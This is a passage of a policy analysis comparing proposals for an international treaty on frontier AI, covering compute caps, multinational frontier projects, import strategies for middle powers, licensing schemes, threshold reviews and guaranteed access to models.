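Critics of the plan point out that Washington could make separate offers or threats to members until fewer remained than the treaty needs. Several of the seven are easy targets. G42's approval to import chips without a licence expires in April 2027, and Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence. Washington could promise Britain a good technology deal.

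Amadori and co-authors concede that the first version of their plan does not deal with this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave, but say the coalition ultimately needs governments that really believe in the danger. A government would be hard to buy off if it thought that even the best outcome of superintelligence was an American empire that dismantled its state.

Much of the plan therefore depends on conviction, and none of the seven governments has yet shown enough. Burnham comes closest, but his Manchester Compact contains no cap. Penalties for leaving would also be hard to enforce, because the remaining members would have to punish those that left while Washington was pressing all of them.

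The critics' other objection is that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to reach superintelligence first if they thought it was two to five years away. Amadori and co-authors agree that economic pressure works best early, which is why they include the right of self-defence. They also think that severe sanctions could slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to build a military deterrent. But Japan and South Korea could hardly build one against the United States, which protects them, and Britain's nuclear missiles are American.

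### The Oxford blueprint

The second plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with substantial AI talent and money but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. The plan comes from 29 researchers and officials, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several people at Oxford University.

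Proponents of a shared frontier project argue that partners can split the cost of training a model because it stays the same however many people use the model. Pooling helps much less with the cost of running the model, which grows with the number of users. They think every other route has a serious flaw. Suppliers can cut off access to closed models, open models lag the frontier by more than six months, and national champions duplicate one another's spending and stay behind.

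Their cost estimates start from Epoch AI's figures for xAI's models and continue the historical trend. The last column of the table is a conversion to FLOP, which assumes that all the money for the cluster buys Blackwell chips at the price Mistral paid in March and that the whole cluster trains one model for 90 days.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
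|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^27 |

Even the 2028 cluster would cost only about 0.1% of the seven states' combined annual GDP. But the cluster estimates already look too low, because the one projected for 2028 would be only slightly larger than Anthropic's existing cluster at New Carlisle. Abecassis and colleagues also cite much higher forecasts by others and warn that their own figures are per run and per cluster, while a leading company may undertake several of each in a year.

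The blueprint's starting point is also optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries outside the United States in October 2025, and 1,079,000 in the United States. By the standard formula, those 79,000 could complete one training run of about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if they worked as a single machine, but they don't. The EU's planned gigafactories would help much more.

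According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left for California years ago, and the project would have to lure them back. Abecassis and colleagues hope to do this with good salaries, shared control and a commitment to safe development.

A project like this is meant to train at about the same scale as the leaders, so a cap that stopped them would stop it too. It therefore has no acceptable range of the kind that suits a smaller national programme. With the usual margin of 2.2 for errors in estimates, the members of a project using the 2028 cluster for a single model would want a cap above about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

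Better methods could bring that down a lot. Abecassis and colleagues expect to come near the frontier without matching the leaders' spending, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that it can be done. A partnership that learned to train as efficiently as Anthropic might be content with a cap of 2 × 10^26. But it would be competing with companies that have both the methods and the chips, and it is unlikely to give up the right to larger runs before it knows whether it needs them.

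The partners expect diplomatic benefits even if they never lead. Abecassis and colleagues say a successful project would give them more influence in negotiating AI rules, so a government could support the project now and a strict treaty later. But it might find strict rules harder to support once thousands of jobs and billions of dollars depend on the project, as France did with Mistral.

### An American-led version

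Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers an allied project without the United States a second-best option, partly because East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. He proposes four institutions centred on the United States.

Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers, starting by requiring notice of large training runs and perhaps later requiring approval before they begin. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would set common standards and check that countries apply them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with the leading companies.

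Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few systems. The joint project would not need a ban on rival training runs, because chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the project. The project would pass those chips on to member countries when the next generation arrived. A national developer could train whatever its older chips allowed, so a fast follower would in effect face a cap that rose with each chip generation but stayed one generation behind.

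Belfield models the joint project on the F-35 fighter, an American programme that allies paid into, with levels of access that depended on their contribution. The clusters would be in the United States, and the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting allies. Of the seven, Belfield lists Britain, France, Japan and South Korea as possible members. He expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent losing chips because they lack a regulator. He also admits that critics could call the arrangement another unfair division like the NPT, and India certainly would.

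The plan made more sense in 2024 than it does now. Belfield assumed that frontier runs would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and cost so much that even the richest companies might want partners. A run of that size would occupy about 74 million H100s for 90 days. He says that better algorithms would weaken the case, and they have since cut the compute that good models need. The June export order also showed allies how Washington behaves when it alone controls access. A junior member of an American project would have a formal claim, but Washington would still control access.

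### Importing, and the price of a serious attempt

Leicht thinks most middle powers should neither build frontier models nor try to regulate them. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, middle-power rules have had at most a marginal effect on frontier developers and are now counterproductive. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that these countries need the best AI because their companies, civil servants and soldiers will face competitors who have it. The countries cannot build it themselves, since even their most ambitious projects aim at the capacity America had a year earlier.

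He worries most about a national champion that is good but not as good as its foreign rivals. Ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on one will convince themselves that the problem is under control, and will push their own industries to use an inferior product to keep the company in business. He would give such companies limited support and put most of the effort into import agreements between governments and foreign developers.

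Those agreements would have to cover three risks. The supplier may raise prices or sell a weaker version, which a buyer can avoid by keeping the ability to switch. It may ration supply when it wants the chips for something else, which a buyer can guard against by using providers in different countries and keeping some computing capacity at home. It may also cut the buyer off completely. Leicht sees no full protection against that, but suggests secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses and a slightly weaker allied model, perhaps Mistral's, as a shared fallback.

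After the cut-off in June, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* what independence would cost if Washington could not be trusted and frontier AI were decisive. His estimate is about $500 billion over four years, and he stresses that his numbers are only meant to be of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
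| Subsidies and payments to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Power supply | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The gap between this and the Oxford estimates arises largely because Leicht counts the experiments, the post-training and the AI agents that write the project's code as well as the final training run. With all 3 million chips training one model for 90 days, the project could reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Even with a tenth of them it could reach 2 × 10^27, so it would be hard to reconcile with any cap in the current proposals.

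He expects the first members to be the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would risk their ties with Washington now. As an EU member, France is the only one of the seven in his founding group. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without a vote, which might suit the Gulf states.

To keep American chips coming, members of a shared frontier project would threaten to withhold what American chipmakers need, such as ASML's machines and, if South Korea joined, memory. Amadori and co-authors' coalition would need the same leverage to press Washington to stop training. A group of states cannot credibly make both threats, so it would have to choose between the two plans early.

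Leicht says he does not expect any of this to happen. He also argues that a fast follower is of little use either way, because if Washington restricts access to frontier models, a follower can't see what to copy, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. His argument leaves out short interruptions like the one in June, during which even a model six months behind would help, as his own idea of using Mistral as a fallback implies.

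### Licences in place of a ban

Drafters have several options between a low cap and no cap that would give national projects some room. The simplest is to license large runs instead of forbidding them. With a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Mistral's largest possible run in 2027, Noetra's in 2028 and most versions of South Korea's frontier programme would need permission. India's and Britain's present models would not.

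In Belfield's version, national regulators grant the licences and the international agency certifies the regulators. This favours states that already have a capable safety institute, especially Britain. States without one would have to build one quickly or depend on someone else's approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is harsher because it would let only members carry out supervised AI work or own the relevant chips, so states that stayed outside would have to give up large-scale AI.

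The restraint depends on the licensing body's willingness to refuse licences. A national regulator will be tempted to approve its own country's champion, and certification may not catch this. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. Developers could also split a large run into several small ones and combine the results, unless the treaty counted compute cumulatively, as South Korea's draft notice does.

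Belfield describes ways to check remotely for undeclared runs. An auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late response might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. A more ambitious scheme would lock chips so that a large run could start only after several governments had signed off electronically. A fast follower would care most about whether it held one of the approval keys, because each holder could veto anyone's large runs.

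### One exempt project

A treaty could set a low cap for everyone and exempt a single project that all members inspect. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* describes such a design, in which an international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and keep AI capabilities within limits that members could adjust. The organisation's decision-making would initially follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German heavy industry under a joint authority after the Second World War.

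A cap combined with a joint frontier project would help states that have good researchers but could never afford a frontier run alone. South Korea, Britain and Japan would get a share in a frontier model while the cap restrained American and Chinese companies. India would benefit too if it could join on equal terms. The UAE could offer a site. France would gain less, because it would have to hold Mistral below the cap and trust the joint project to make up for it.

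The main obstacle to a shared frontier project is that the leaders would have to merge their own projects into it. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because each side would use it to steal from the other. If each superpower instead had its own project exempt from the cap, the cap would restrain only their smaller rivals.

Members could also cheat by using the joint laboratory's methods at home. A researcher who spends two years there brings those methods back, much as Leicht wants his project to learn American methods by hiring staff from American laboratories. A member could then train an excellent model below the cap while its partners paid for the research. Inspectors can count a national cluster's chips but cannot easily check what its staff learned elsewhere.

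### A binding core for extreme risks

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, limits the treaty by subject. States would accept binding rules only for loss of control over the most advanced systems and for misuse of AI in biological, cyber or military attacks. They would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and everything else would stay a national matter.

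Stauffacher models his proposal on bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on stricter rules for the few banks whose collapse could bring down the world's financial system and left the rest to national supervisors. Regulators choose those banks by size and by judging how connected and how replaceable they are. Stauffacher would likewise apply the binding rules only to AI models with both training compute somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and demonstrated abilities well beyond the previous best.

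Every fast follower gains from this, because a national model that trails the leaders would not meet the second condition, however large it is. Countries that import AI would also lose little. Stauffacher argues that no country gives up anything it needs by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger all of them.

A rule that requires both conditions may cover almost no models, though. At 10^27, few if any current models would meet the compute condition. At 10^26, most recent Claude models would still not be covered. A company could also improve its models in small steps, none of them "well beyond" the last, and reach the same level in a year. Some banks have tried something similar by shrinking their balance sheets just before the annual count. Requiring only one of the two conditions would close most of these gaps, but it would also cover large national runs that pose no new danger.

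### A number that changes on schedule

Stauffacher proposes that the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI review the threshold at regular intervals, because any fixed number goes out of date. Regular reviews appeal to states that disagree about which way the threshold should move. France could sign hoping that the number would rise, and Britain hoping that better evidence of danger would bring it down.

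The outcome would then depend on what happens when members can't agree. If the old threshold stays, any state that prefers it only has to block the review, and the treaty weakens as training methods improve. If the threshold falls automatically unless members vote to keep it, safety-minded states have the advantage, and states with growing programmes, such as South Korea, have to contest a lower limit at every review. France asked the European Commission to revise its threshold by August 2025, and the Commission kept it.

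A published review date also gives developers a reason to rush. A company that expected the cap to fall in January would start its largest run in the autumn, and models are hard to take away once they exist. Reviewers could discourage this by applying the new cap to runs already under way, but a national project that had spent most of its budget would then lose that money. Frequent small changes to the cap would cause less trouble than rare large ones.

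### Guaranteed access

The last design leaves the threshold low and compensates states by giving every member a right to use the largest models, which licensed developers would train under supervision. India and Japan would benefit most, since they have large economies and would take a long time to reach the frontier themselves. The design would do little for Mistral, which sells its models partly on customers' fear of losing access to foreign ones.

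Belfield offers two ways to deliver access. Users could reach the model over the internet from a central site, which is safer but lets one party switch it off. Or the developers could transfer the weights to licensed companies in each member state, much as a central enrichment plant could send fuel to nuclear power stations under inspection. The second option is a much better guarantee of access, but every copy adds a risk that someone will steal the model or secretly retrain it to do dangerous things.

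Suppliers could technically keep the promise but undermine it by offering last year's model, slowing the service at busy times or claiming security problems whenever a dispute arose. A treaty would need to specify how far the foreign version may lag behind the domestic one and what compensation suppliers owe if it lags further. Stauffacher warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never delivered the peaceful technology that the NPT promised in return for restraint. He wants the benefits promised under an AI treaty to be funded and delivered early.

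Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests a firmer guarantee, placing American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, so that Washington would have something to lose by breaking the deal. Data centres in the Gulf already come close to this, because the chips are on the host's territory. The essay also suggests training superintelligent systems to keep giving middle powers equal access to frontier AI. That would need inspectors who could tell what goals a model had learned, which is beyond present methods.
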